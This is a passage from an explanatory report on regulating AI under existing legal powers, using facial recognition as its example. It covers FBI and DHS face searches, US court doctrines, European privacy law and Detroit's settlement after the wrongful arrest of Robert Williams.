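# Governing AI under existing legal authority: lessons from biometric regulation

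## What existing authority means, and why facial recognition tests it

Existing authority, or general authority, is a broad legal power that a legislature granted before a technology existed or without regard to it, and that an agency now relies on to use or restrict that technology. Examples include a police force's duty to prevent and detect crime and a consumer regulator's mandate to stop unfair business practices. A specific statute, by contrast, names the technology and sets conditions on it. Legislatures tend to write specific statutes late, and until they do, most of what a government does about a new technology rests on older, vaguer laws.

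*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a review by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, traces the technology to the 1960s, when researchers mapped facial features by hand and got computers to recognise up to ten faces. Automated systems followed in the 1990s, and commercial use became widespread in the 2010s. When the Service published the review in May 2026, developers, officials and academics still disagreed about what the term "facial recognition" covers, and Congress was still considering whether to legislate. Some states and cities had already acted, mostly to limit police use.

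### Using a technology and restraining it

Arguments about "existing law" often confuse an agency's general power to use a technology itself with a general power to restrain someone else's use. The FBI and the US immigration agencies have relied on general powers to run face searches, treating the software as another way to do work that older statutes already assign to them. The federal Fair Housing Act, by contrast, restrains use. It contains no rule about cameras, but the Congressional Research Service points out that a public housing agency could violate it with a face-recognition entry system that mistakenly shut out a disproportionate number of residents of one race. The US government's export-control order of June 2026 against models from Anthropic, an American AI developer, is also a restraint.

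A company that receives an order knows about it at once, can estimate its losses, and has lawyers. A person whose face an agency has run through a database usually never learns of it, so the agency's interpretation of its powers can stand for years before a judge reviews it. Reading old laws broadly gives regulators more power over careless developers, but it also gives police more freedom to watch crowds. People who welcome one of those results often object to the other.

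Government purchasing is hard to classify as either use or restraint. An agency that refuses to buy a product, or attaches terms to the contract, is deciding about its own use, but the US government is such a large customer that these decisions can change how an industry behaves.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether older powers could support a full oversight regime, meaning the tracking and licensing of AI hardware, the creation of the most capable models, and their release. It judged five sources of power the most promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. It concluded that a complete regime would almost certainly need new legislation, even though it had deliberately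 included powers that would face serious legal challenge if an agency used them this way. The survey is useful but dated. It is from about 2024, when President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Verification, identification and false matches

A facial recognition system detects a face in an image, converts its features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares that template with one or more others to produce a similarity score. The system reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold that an operator sets. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database to find out whose face it is. Live facial recognition is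 a form of identification in which cameras scan passers-by in real time and software compares them with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are seeking.

Either kind of system can make a false positive, reporting a match between two different people, or a false negative, missing a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Verification makes one comparison per person, while identification compares each person with every entry in the database, so its chance of a false positive grows with the size of the database. If each comparison has a chance *f* of a false match and the database holds *n* faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *f* when that product is small. An algorithm that makes one false match per million comparisons will therefore wrongly flag about one passer-by in a thousand against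 a watchlist of 1,000 faces.

Suppose, as an invented example, that cameras scan 50,000 passers-by, 20 of whom are on the watchlist. The system finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 49,980 people, or about 50. Officers then receive about 68 alerts, and roughly three in four point to the wrong person, even though the system correctly ignores 99.9% of the people who are not on the watchlist.

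This happens because there are about 2,500 other people in the crowd for every wanted person, so even with a small error rate, false alerts outnumber correct ones. Cutting the false-alert rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the share of correct alerts to about 78%, as would having ten times as many wanted people in the crowd. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to an officer deciding whether to stop someone unless the officer also has some idea of how many wanted people are likely to be in the street.

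Average error rates also don't show which groups the errors affect most. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 study, conducted with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, that tested some current systems that rely on older, nonproprietary methods. In certain realistic scenarios, the systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but only about 76% of darker-skinned subjects. A failure to detect a face can lock a tenant out of a building, and a false match in a police search can put an innocent person in jail. General legal powers seldom distinguish between these situations because their drafters had neither in mind.

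### How US courts test a claim of power

A challenger in a US federal court must first have standing. According to FindLaw's *Article III Standing Requirements*, this requires a concrete injury, a link between that injury and the challenged conduct, and a remedy that the court can grant. Secret surveillance makes the injury very hard to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the plaintiffs feared that the government would intercept their international communications and had spent money to protect them. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and a reasonable fear was not enough. Someone who suspects that a facial recognition camera has identified them would have much the same problem.

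Congress also can't easily remove this obstacle by creating a right to sue. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Article III Standing* that two Supreme Court decisions, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), have cast serious doubt on Congress's power to create rights that people can enforce in federal court, because a plaintiff must now prove concrete harm as well as a breach of the statute. It can be easier to sue in state court, since some state constitutions set a lower bar.

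A challenger who has standing will usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Its central provision, which appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011), requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" (roughly, action without sensible reasons), that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or that skips a procedure the law requires. However, the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the Act, so a litigant who objects to a presidential order must generally bring the APA claim against the department that carries it out.

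Challengers can fall back on a claim that officials acted ultra vires, beyond the powers that the law gives them. Courts can hear such claims even where no statute provides for review, but the U.S. Supreme Court limited them sharply in *NRC v. Texas* in June 2025. Texas and a private company had objected to a federal licence for storing spent nuclear fuel, and neither had become a party to the licensing proceeding. The Court held that an ordinary argument that the agency misread its statute is not enough. The agency must have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition. The Court borrowed a lower court's comparison of such claims to "a Hail Mary pass". Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* is more optimistic about challengers' prospects, arguing that courts have long been more generous when the target is the President or the complaint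 is constitutional.

Once a case is properly in court, the judges have to decide how far the statute's general words reach. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's "permissible" reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now interpret statutes for themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one that dates from about the time of enactment and has stayed consistent, but this is little help to an agency applying a decades-old statute to a language model for the first time. Congress can also still give an agency discretion, in which case the court sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. *Loper Bright* therefore weakens an agency's position most when its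 claim rests on an ambiguous word, and much less when the statute openly leaves the choice to the agency.

Judges apply a further test, the major questions doctrine, to the largest claims of power. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The agency had relied on a part of the Clean Air Act that it had used only a handful of times since 1970 to issue limits so strict that existing coal plants could not meet them just by running more cleanly. The industry would have had to shift generation to gas, wind and solar power, and the agency projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The Court held that a decision of such economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization" and found none. It stressed that the agency had claimed a sweeping new power under an old and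 little-used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

A federal licensing scheme for AI models that rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, would look much like that. The doctrine applies less readily to an agency's own use of a tool. A police department that buys face-search software has far less economic effect than an agency that reorganises the electricity supply, though a lawyer might argue that identifying people in crowds is politically significant enough for the doctrine to apply.

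The most recent major ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerns emergency powers. On 20 February, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 does not let the President impose tariffs. The government relied on two words in a long sentence, "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by sixteen others. The majority reasoned that when Congress grants the power to tax, it does so separately and expressly, and that none of the statute's other verbs, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", involves raising revenue.

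The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that only three Justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts's statement that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies therefore does not bind lower courts. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The binding reasoning probably matters more for AI. A charge on foreign access to a model would conflict with the tariff ruling, while an order that blocks a transaction stays close to the words Congress used. Even then, IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and it requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad.

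### The European test: "in accordance with the law"

European human rights law limits the state's own use of technology through Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law", serves an aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "in accordance with the law" as a requirement about the law's quality as well as its existence. Domestic law must provide some basis for the interference, people must be able to find that law and foresee in reasonable detail how it could apply to them, and it must limit official discretion tightly enough to guard against arbitrary use.

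Police had intercepted the telephone calls of James Malone, an antiques dealer. An English judge rejected his claim in 1979, essentially because no English law forbade the tapping. In *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because English law did not set out clearly enough when and how officials could use the power. South Wales Police failed the same test in the Court of Appeal in 2020, in the *Bridges* case over live facial recognition.

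US law has no close equivalent to the European test. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but courts have traditionally given little protection to what people show in public, including their faces. An American agency can therefore often run a face search under a broad investigative power without pointing to any rule about who may search, whom they may search for, and how long they may keep the images. The European test lets a citizen challenge the lack of such rules. It does much less to constrain private companies, because it doesn't by itself give regulators the power to stop a developer from releasing a product.

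### Why biometrics is a fair first comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the products that companies build on them. Biometrics, the recognition of people from bodily or behavioural traits such as faces and fingerprints, is a fair first comparison because it is an AI technology that spread widely before most legislatures had named it in a statute. Illinois, which passed a biometric privacy law in 2008, was an early exception. Governments were also heavy users of the technology they were supposed to oversee, and they struggled to define it. A public housing bill before the current Congress would define facial recognition to include any system that logs features of the face, head or body to infer emotion or location, while another bill covers only systems that establish identity. A broad definition could cover the face unlock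 on a phone, and a narrow one may miss later technologies. Defining "frontier" models in law is harder still, because the most capable models keep changing. The comparison is limited, because facial recognition performs a few related tasks and disputes over it mostly concern who uses it and where. General-purpose models have no fixed list of uses, and some of the worry about them concerns their creation and release, before any customer uses them.

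## US federal agencies: face searches from FBI files to immigration street stops

In September 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights, an independent body that advises Congress and the President, reported that no federal law expressly regulates how federal agencies use facial recognition. Agencies that use it cite statutes on other subjects, such as driver records, aviation security and border control, as their authority. Some of these statutes support the practice more directly than others. Congress ordered biometric checks at the border, while the FBI's searches of driver's-licence photos rest on an exception in a privacy law. Immigration officers now scan faces on city streets, and Illinois and Chicago argued in a 2026 lawsuit that no statute allows them to.

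### The FBI and driver's-licence photos

The FBI runs two face-search services. The Next Generation Identification-Interstate Photo System is a national database of mugshots and other criminal photos, to which police forces around the country can submit a picture of an unknown person. Facial Analysis, Comparison and Evaluation (FACE) Services is a unit that runs searches for the FBI's own agents and can search far more photos. *Are federal facial recognition programs supported by existing law?*, an article in the trade publication FCW about a House Oversight Committee hearing on 4 June 2019, put the total at 641 million photos from the State and Defense Departments and 21 state governments. That is nearly twice the US population, because many people appear more than once and the files include foreign visa applicants. The unit could search about 411 million photos and 16 states' files in 2016,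 when it was examined by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and no new federal statute accounts for the growth since then.

Kimberly Del Greco, then a deputy assistant director at the FBI, told the committee that the bureau did not perform real-time recognition and did not declare "true matches". Officers needed an open investigation or an open "assessment" before they could run a search. The second condition is easy to meet, because FBI agents may open an assessment for an authorised purpose without any factual basis for suspecting a particular person. The interstate system then automatically returns between two and 50 possible matches. Normally at most one can be the right person, and none is if the person is not in the files, so the safeguard against misidentification is human review of the list.

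Members of both parties asked which law allowed this. Del Greco cited the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 and unspecified state laws that were older than the technology. She said the FBI was "just leveraging that state law".

Congress wrote the 1994 act to keep driver records private, which makes it an odd source of power for a search programme. A stalker had murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989 after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. The act forbids state motor vehicle departments to disclose personal information, including photographs, but one of its exceptions covers use by any government agency, including a law enforcement agency, in carrying out its functions.

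The wording of the exception gives the FBI a decent argument, because identifying a suspect is plainly a police function and the exception sets no limits on method. But the exception only lifts a prohibition on the states. The FBI's own power has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from an old statute that directs the Attorney General to collect and preserve identification and crime records. The exception also suits a different kind of request. An officer in 1994 typically had a name or a number plate and wanted the matching record. A face search starts without a name and compares one picture with the photo of every licence holder in the state. A legislature that let its motor vehicle department answer requests about a known name or plate had not obviously agreed to face searches.

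Photos that people must provide in order to drive have become a permanent part of the pool police search for suspects. The FBI could reasonably argue that any single search leaves almost nobody worse off, since the software discards nearly all of the faces and an examiner sees only a short list, but this argument is weaker when applied to the cumulative effect. Courts have had little chance to settle the matter because licence holders don't see the searches happen.

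The FBI's face searches are subject to some general laws, including the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires agencies to publish notices describing the systems in which they keep records about people. GAO found in 2016 that the Justice Department and the FBI had not published these notices on time for their face-search programmes. At the 2019 hearing, Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, said that the problem persisted, and five of the 2016 recommendations remained open. GAO can only make recommendations, so an agency that ignores them for three years mostly risks criticism at a congressional hearing.

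In June 2021 the GAO reported that 20 of the 42 federal agencies it surveyed, all of which employ law enforcement officers, owned a facial recognition system or used someone else's. Fourteen had used outside systems, such as those of state police forces or private companies, to support criminal investigations, and 13 of those agencies did not track which outside systems their staff used. One agency first told the GAO that its staff used no outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

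These agencies could hardly have checked each search against a legal authority when they did not know about the searches. The laws that Del Greco cited also do not cover some of the outside systems. Clearview AI, a company whose services several federal agencies have used, built its database by copying photos from websites and social media, which a statute about driver records does not cover. In 2023 GAO reviewed seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security Departments that had bought commercial or nonprofit search services. All seven had started using the services without requiring any training in facial recognition, and staff ran about 60,000 searches without that requirement in place.

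### Airports and the border

Facial recognition has a much firmer legal basis at the border. In 1996 Congress ordered the government to build a system that would match foreign nationals' arrivals with their departures, mainly to find people who overstay their visas. After the September 2001 attacks, it added biometrics. A 2004 statute calls for a biometric entry and exit system, and requires exit data from everyone who must provide biometric data on entry. Congress later set aside up to $1 billion from visa fees to pay for it. These provisions don't mention facial recognition by name, but any ordinary definition of biometrics includes faces.

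Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency responsible for ports of entry, meets this duty with software called the Traveler Verification Service. A camera photographs the traveller, and the software compares the picture with templates made from passport and visa photos, earlier border inspections and other encounters with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department. For a flight, CBP can build the comparison set in advance from the passenger list, which keeps the set small. If the set holds 300 people and the software makes one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly match about one traveller in 3,300.

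The entry-exit statutes concern foreign nationals, but citizens board in the same queues, and CBP officers cannot tell the two groups apart by looking. CBP has reasoned that it may offer the same face check to Americans because they must carry a passport when they enter or leave the country and must show that it is theirs. Offering the check is easier to defend than requiring it. In December 2019 CBP dropped a plan to make face scans compulsory for citizens after privacy groups and members of Congress objected. Citizens could decline the photograph and have an officer inspect their passport instead, and CBP promised to keep citizens' photos only until it had verified their identity.

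In October 2025 DHS issued a final rule, effective 26 December, that allows CBP to photograph all foreign nationals when they enter or leave the country by air, land or sea. Earlier regulations had limited exit checks to pilot programmes at no more than 15 airports and seaports and had exempted children under 14, people over 79 and most Canadians. Participation remains voluntary for US citizens. DHS had proposed the rule in 2020, taken public comments and named the statutes it relied on, so opponents can challenge a published text and a court can review the record behind it.

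The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a weaker claim. At the 2019 hearing Austin Gould, a TSA assistant administrator, defended a CBP pilot programme in Atlanta that scanned international travellers at bag drop and boarding. He cited the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001, which created TSA and made it responsible for screening passengers and baggage. Mark Meadows, a Republican who sat on the House transportation committee, objected that "we never envisioned any of this" and that no appropriation specifically allowed it.

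Meadows's objection is legally weaker than it might seem, because judges interpret the words that Congress enacted, and broad words often cover technologies that nobody had in mind. The 2001 act contains a provision that lets TSA use biometric and other technologies to stop a person who might be a danger from boarding an aircraft. That provision would easily cover a watchlist check. Confirming the identity of every passenger, nearly all of whom are harmless, requires the more general screening power, which TSA has relied on as it has moved face checks from pilot projects to ordinary security checkpoints. Most of these checks are one-to-one, and travellers may decline them, but that right rests on TSA's own policy, so TSA could withdraw it.

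### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers began running face searches away from ports of entry in about June 2025, when DHS launched a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, or scans their fingerprints, and the app looks for a match in several government databases, including a Border Patrol arrest system, the Traveler Verification Service and IDENT, the department's main biometric database, which also holds immigration histories. Officers can therefore use photos collected for border checks to help identify people hundreds of miles inland.

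The fullest public description of the app is in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the State of Illinois and City of Chicago filed in federal court on 12 January. It is a litigant's account that no court has tested, although much of its section on the app relies on DHS's own documents. According to the complaint, officers have used the app in the field more than 100,000 times since its launch. Officers give people no chance to decline. DHS keeps every photo and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of US citizens. A DHS privacy review from February 2025 allows officers to scan anyone they encounter and that person's associates, and acknowledges that some will be citizens.

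According to that review, officers do not know a person's citizenship when they first meet them and will use the app to find out. This is a sensible account of why the tool is useful, but it also creates a legal problem. Immigration officers' best-known power to question people without a warrant covers only "any alien or person believed to be an alien". Under that wording, the belief seems to come before the questioning, but an officer using the app scans a face in order to form the belief.

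DHS's rules had recently been stricter. Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, required testing for bias and a review of every use by the department's privacy and civil rights offices. It also let citizens opt out of face recognition outside law enforcement and barred officers from treating a match as the sole basis for enforcement action. DHS rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, the same month as the privacy review that covers Mobile Fortify. For the border system, by comparison, CBP had published a 49-page assessment in 2018 and further assessments for each phase of testing. A department can cancel even a detailed, well-designed internal directive without asking Congress or the public.

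The loss of the rule against relying on a match alone matters because searching a large database can produce many false matches. When the software checks a face against a flight's passenger list, it compares it with only a few hundred others. Against 100 million photos, an algorithm that makes one false match per million comparisons would produce about 100 false matches per search. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches, and phone pictures taken in poor street light make both problems worse. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had described a match in the app as a definitive determination of someone's status. He said officers could trust it over a birth certificate.

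Illinois and Chicago describe three encounters from Operation Midway Blitz, a DHS immigration campaign. Two agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez, a US citizen, on his way home from the gym. He had no identification, and the agents handcuffed him in their car, scanned his face and then acknowledged his citizenship. In October 2025 masked agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Aurora. One of them, a 16-year-old, said he was a citizen but did not have his school ID with him, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" Later that month agents pulled over a man on his way to work. He told them he was a citizen, and they photographed him and asked him to take off his hat so they could run a search.

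DHS could cite the Gutierrez case in its defence, since the scan supported what he had told the agents and may have shortened the stop. The opposite reading is that a citizen had to give up a biometric record, which the department will hold until about 2040, to get out of handcuffs he should not have been in. The two readings accept the same facts but differ over whether the stop was lawful. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports a related allegation that agents also photographed and recorded bystanders and protesters.

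By June 2026 there was a plan to give a version of the app to more than 1,200 local police departments. The most obvious legal route is section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets DHS delegate certain immigration functions to state and local officers under written agreements. Officers acting under such an agreement have at most the powers of a federal immigration officer, so if federal law does not allow ICE to scan people at will, it does not allow them to either. The plan would also give the tool to departments for which immigration is a secondary task, and local police have already made wrongful arrests based on false matches.

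### Illinois and Chicago go to court

Illinois and Chicago challenged seven federal policies together, including roving patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of tear gas. Their argument on biometrics relied on the rule that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Congress told DHS to collect biometrics from visa applicants and at points of entry and exit. Away from the border, it provided for fingerprinting and photographing foreign nationals once the government has begun removal proceedings against them. Illinois and Chicago argued that Congress had therefore identified the situations in which DHS may collect biometrics, and that these do not include street stops.

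Whether that succeeds depends on what the court infers from the statute's silence. Under the provision on removal proceedings, officials "shall provide for" the fingerprinting and photographing of each foreign national aged 14 or over in such proceedings, but the provision contains no word such as "only". Illinois and Chicago ask the court to infer that Congress, by naming one group, excluded the rest. Courts often reason this way, particularly when a statute is detailed. DHS could answer that a duty to photograph some people is consistent with discretion to photograph others, and that photographing people is a natural part of questioning them about their right to be in the country. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have to choose between these readings for themselves.

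The answer based on questioning would still cover only people whom an officer already has reason to believe are foreign nationals, not a 16-year-old on a bicycle who says he is American. It also would not easily explain the 15 years of storage, because the questioning is over once the app has confirmed that someone is a citizen.

The complaint also includes a fallback claim under the Administrative Procedure Act that, even if DHS had the power, it changed course without giving reasons. CBP used to scan citizens only with their consent and only at ports of entry, and ICE used to scan people in removal proceedings. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change, explain it, and take account of those who relied on the old one. Illinois and Chicago say that DHS did none of this. The claim looks strong, but winning it would achieve less than a ruling that DHS lacked the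 power, because an agency that loses only for failing to give reasons can supply them and continue the policy.

The two governments based their own claim of injury on Illinois law. The state constitution protects people against invasions of privacy, and its drafters feared that government might use new technology to build a general bank of personal information. The Illinois Supreme Court has required some individual suspicion before a grand jury can demand even a fingerprint. An Illinois statute also regulates companies' use of biometrics. The plaintiffs argued that indiscriminate federal scanning makes all these protections worthless.

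In the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026), which the two sides filed in February, government lawyers listed the issues they thought the court might have to address, and nearly all concerned whether it could hear the case at all. They disputed standing, denied that there was any "final agency action" to review, and suggested that the law left such decisions to the agency's discretion. They also questioned whether the immigration statutes protect Illinois and Chicago, and cited *NRC v. Texas* against the ultra vires claims.

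Two Supreme Court precedents make it especially hard for a state to challenge federal face scans. *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) held that a state cannot sue the federal government on behalf of its citizens, so Illinois must show harm to itself rather than to Gutierrez. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court found that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests. Illinois can argue that the second case is different because it objects to too much enforcement, but it still has to explain how scanning a resident's face injures the state government.

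The dispute over final agency action matters even more for Mobile Fortify. A final action must mark the end of the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences, as a published rule plainly does. The app came with no rule, and Illinois and Chicago say that DHS has identified no policy that governs its use. That absence would be a powerful argument against the programme in a European court, but in an American court it helps the defendant, who can argue that there is nothing definite to review. The plaintiffs tried to get round this by treating the unrestricted use of the app as itself a policy.

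The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* shows that the government moved to dismiss on 16 March 2026 and filed its last brief on that motion on 8 May. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the whole case for lack of standing on 30 November, nearly eleven months after the complaint.

Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026) quotes the main reasoning. A plaintiff who wants an order against future conduct must face a real and immediate threat of harm on the day the lawsuit begins. The surge had started in September 2025, but Ellis wrote that by 12 January it "had largely died down" and the administration had turned its attention to Minnesota. Illinois and Chicago had anticipated this problem, alleging that about 100 Border Patrol agents were still in the state and quoting a commander, Gregory Bovino, who had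 promised in December to be there "for years". Ellis found that the facts in the complaint did not match its rhetoric.

An earlier case also weighed against the plaintiffs. In November 2025, Ellis restricted agents' use of force against protesters and journalists, but the federal appeals court in Chicago froze that order and later vacated it over doubts about standing. Ellis thought the new complaint did nothing to resolve those doubts.

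Ellis said that the ruling neither condoned the government's conduct nor expressed a view on the merits. It is therefore still unsettled whether DHS may scan and store the faces of people who are neither at the border nor in removal proceedings, and the legal status of Mobile Fortify has not changed.

The timing of a lawsuit determines who must prove whether the conduct will resume. If a government stops its conduct after someone has sued, it can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, but it then bears the heavy burden of showing that it will not start again. Ellis noted that the government had not tried to argue mootness, probably for that reason. If the conduct fades before anyone sues, the plaintiff must prove that it will return. Illinois and Chicago lost partly because they waited four months to sue, presumably while gathering evidence for their 103-page complaint. A federal campaign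 that moves from city to city can leave before plaintiffs who take that long have filed.

The dismissal was without prejudice, and the state and city have until 1 February 2027 to file again. Ellis advised them to limit any new complaint to policies in which they have "a direct interest" and which agents are actively enforcing at the time (Chicago Sun-Times report, reproduced in Miller 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). The biometric claim might do better on its own. There may not be 200 agents in Chicago in a given month, but the app remains available to them, and DHS still holds the photos that it took there. The plaintiffs could argue that storing the photos is a harm that continues after the agents have left. Residents whom agents have scanned could make that argument more easily than the state, because they would not need to show that a government had suffered an injury.

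### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several statutes to settle these questions. The most sweeping, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, was first introduced in 2020. It would bar federal agencies from using the technology unless Congress explicitly authorised the use and set conditions on it. Agencies now proceed under general statutes until someone stops them. Under the bill, Del Greco's answer to the Oversight Committee would no longer be enough. The narrower Facial Recognition Act, which a group of House Democrats introduced in 2022, would allow police searches with a warrant in cases of serious violent crime.

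Other bills deal with single programmes. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, from the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican John Kennedy, would put the right to decline a TSA face scan into law and restrict what TSA keeps. It is one of the few proposals with support in both parties, but in July 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee took it off its agenda after travel companies and trade groups objected. In early 2026 Thompson introduced a bill to confine Mobile Fortify to ports of entry, and Senator Edward Markey and others proposed the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition.

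None of these bills has become law. The ones aimed at immigration enforcement had Democratic sponsors in a Republican-controlled Congress, and they would have needed the signature of the President whose enforcement campaign they were meant to restrain. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

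## Local police in the United States, and the city bans

Local police began using face searches with even less legislation behind them than federal agencies had. Congress had at least ordered biometric checks at the border, but a city police department usually relied on its general duty, under state law and the city charter, to investigate crime and arrest offenders. That duty leaves the choice of methods to the police. A department could buy the software through ordinary purchasing or ask another agency to run the search.

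Detroit's police department bought face-search software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. The Michigan State Police run searches for approved local departments, so a department can use the technology without owning it.

Officers rarely needed a judge's permission to run a face search, since the Fourth Amendment gives little protection to faces that people show in public. The amendment does require probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The main legal check therefore comes after the search, when an officer asks for an arrest warrant, and it works only if the officer describes the evidence honestly to the magistrate.

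### How a search result put Robert Williams in jail

The best-documented failure is the case of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. His lawyers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gave his account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), and Detroit settled before a trial could test it.

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He spent two minutes in the shop, and the cameras never got a clear view of his face. Police did not begin investigating until March 2019, five months later, when they sent a still from the video to the state police for a face search. The state police sent back Williams's name because the software had matched the still to his expired driving licence. The state also held his current licence photo, and the search's failure to pick it out as a likely match should have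 raised doubts. The state police report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause.

A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, instead showed six photos to a loss-prevention contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. She compared the photos with a still while Bussa stood nearby, and picked Williams. Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. It reported a "hit" and a photo identification but did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. A magistrate issued the warrant in August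 2019.

In September 2019 the department barred face searches for non-violent thefts, but it did not apply the policy to searches it had already run. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. James Craig, then the police chief, later called the detective's work "sloppy" and estimated that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

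The contractor's identification added very little, although it looked like independent evidence. A face search picks out people who resemble the image, so if it picks an innocent person, a witness is likely to see the same resemblance. In an invented example, face searches point to the right person half the time, and witnesses pick the real culprit 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. A positive identification then raises the chance of guilt only from 50% to about 57%. If police had instead found the suspect some other way, with the same 50% chance of guilt, and witnesses picked innocent suspects 10% of the time, the identification would raise that chance to about 89%.

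### What Detroit agreed to

Williams sued under a general civil rights statute from 1871 that lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The case ended in June 2024 with detailed rules of the kind a legislature might have written. Detroit also agreed to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024, Associated Press).

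The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Detroit admitted no liability, but its police may no longer show a witness a suspect's photo in a lineup based on a face match alone. They must first have independent and reliable evidence. To seek an arrest warrant, they need further evidence beyond the match and a lineup identification, and two supervisors must approve the request. Officers may run searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion, and only on still images. The policy bars live and mobile face recognition and any use of the technology to assess immigration status.

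Other terms address particular mistakes in Williams's case. Witnesses must have seen the crime, must view the photos one at a time, and must not learn that a face search produced a lead. Investigators must record how many other photos of the same person the database contained, which would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence. Prosecutors receive the paperwork, so defence lawyers may see it too. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) described these as the best practices in the country for forces that insist on using the technology, though the ACLU would prefer that they not use it.

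The settlement is stronger than the 2019 policy because a judge can enforce it. In February 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. That arrest also began with a face search, and the city already had a rule that a match was only a lead. But the court can enforce the settlement only until June 2028, after which the city's Board of Police Commissioners could approve weaker rules.

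BridgeDetroit reports that the department ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, while 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. Stricter checks by examiners may explain the lower yield, or nine searches may be too few to show anything. The department says it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so there is no way to tell how many crimes went unsolved because it searched less. It has completed the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

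### Wrongful arrests in other places

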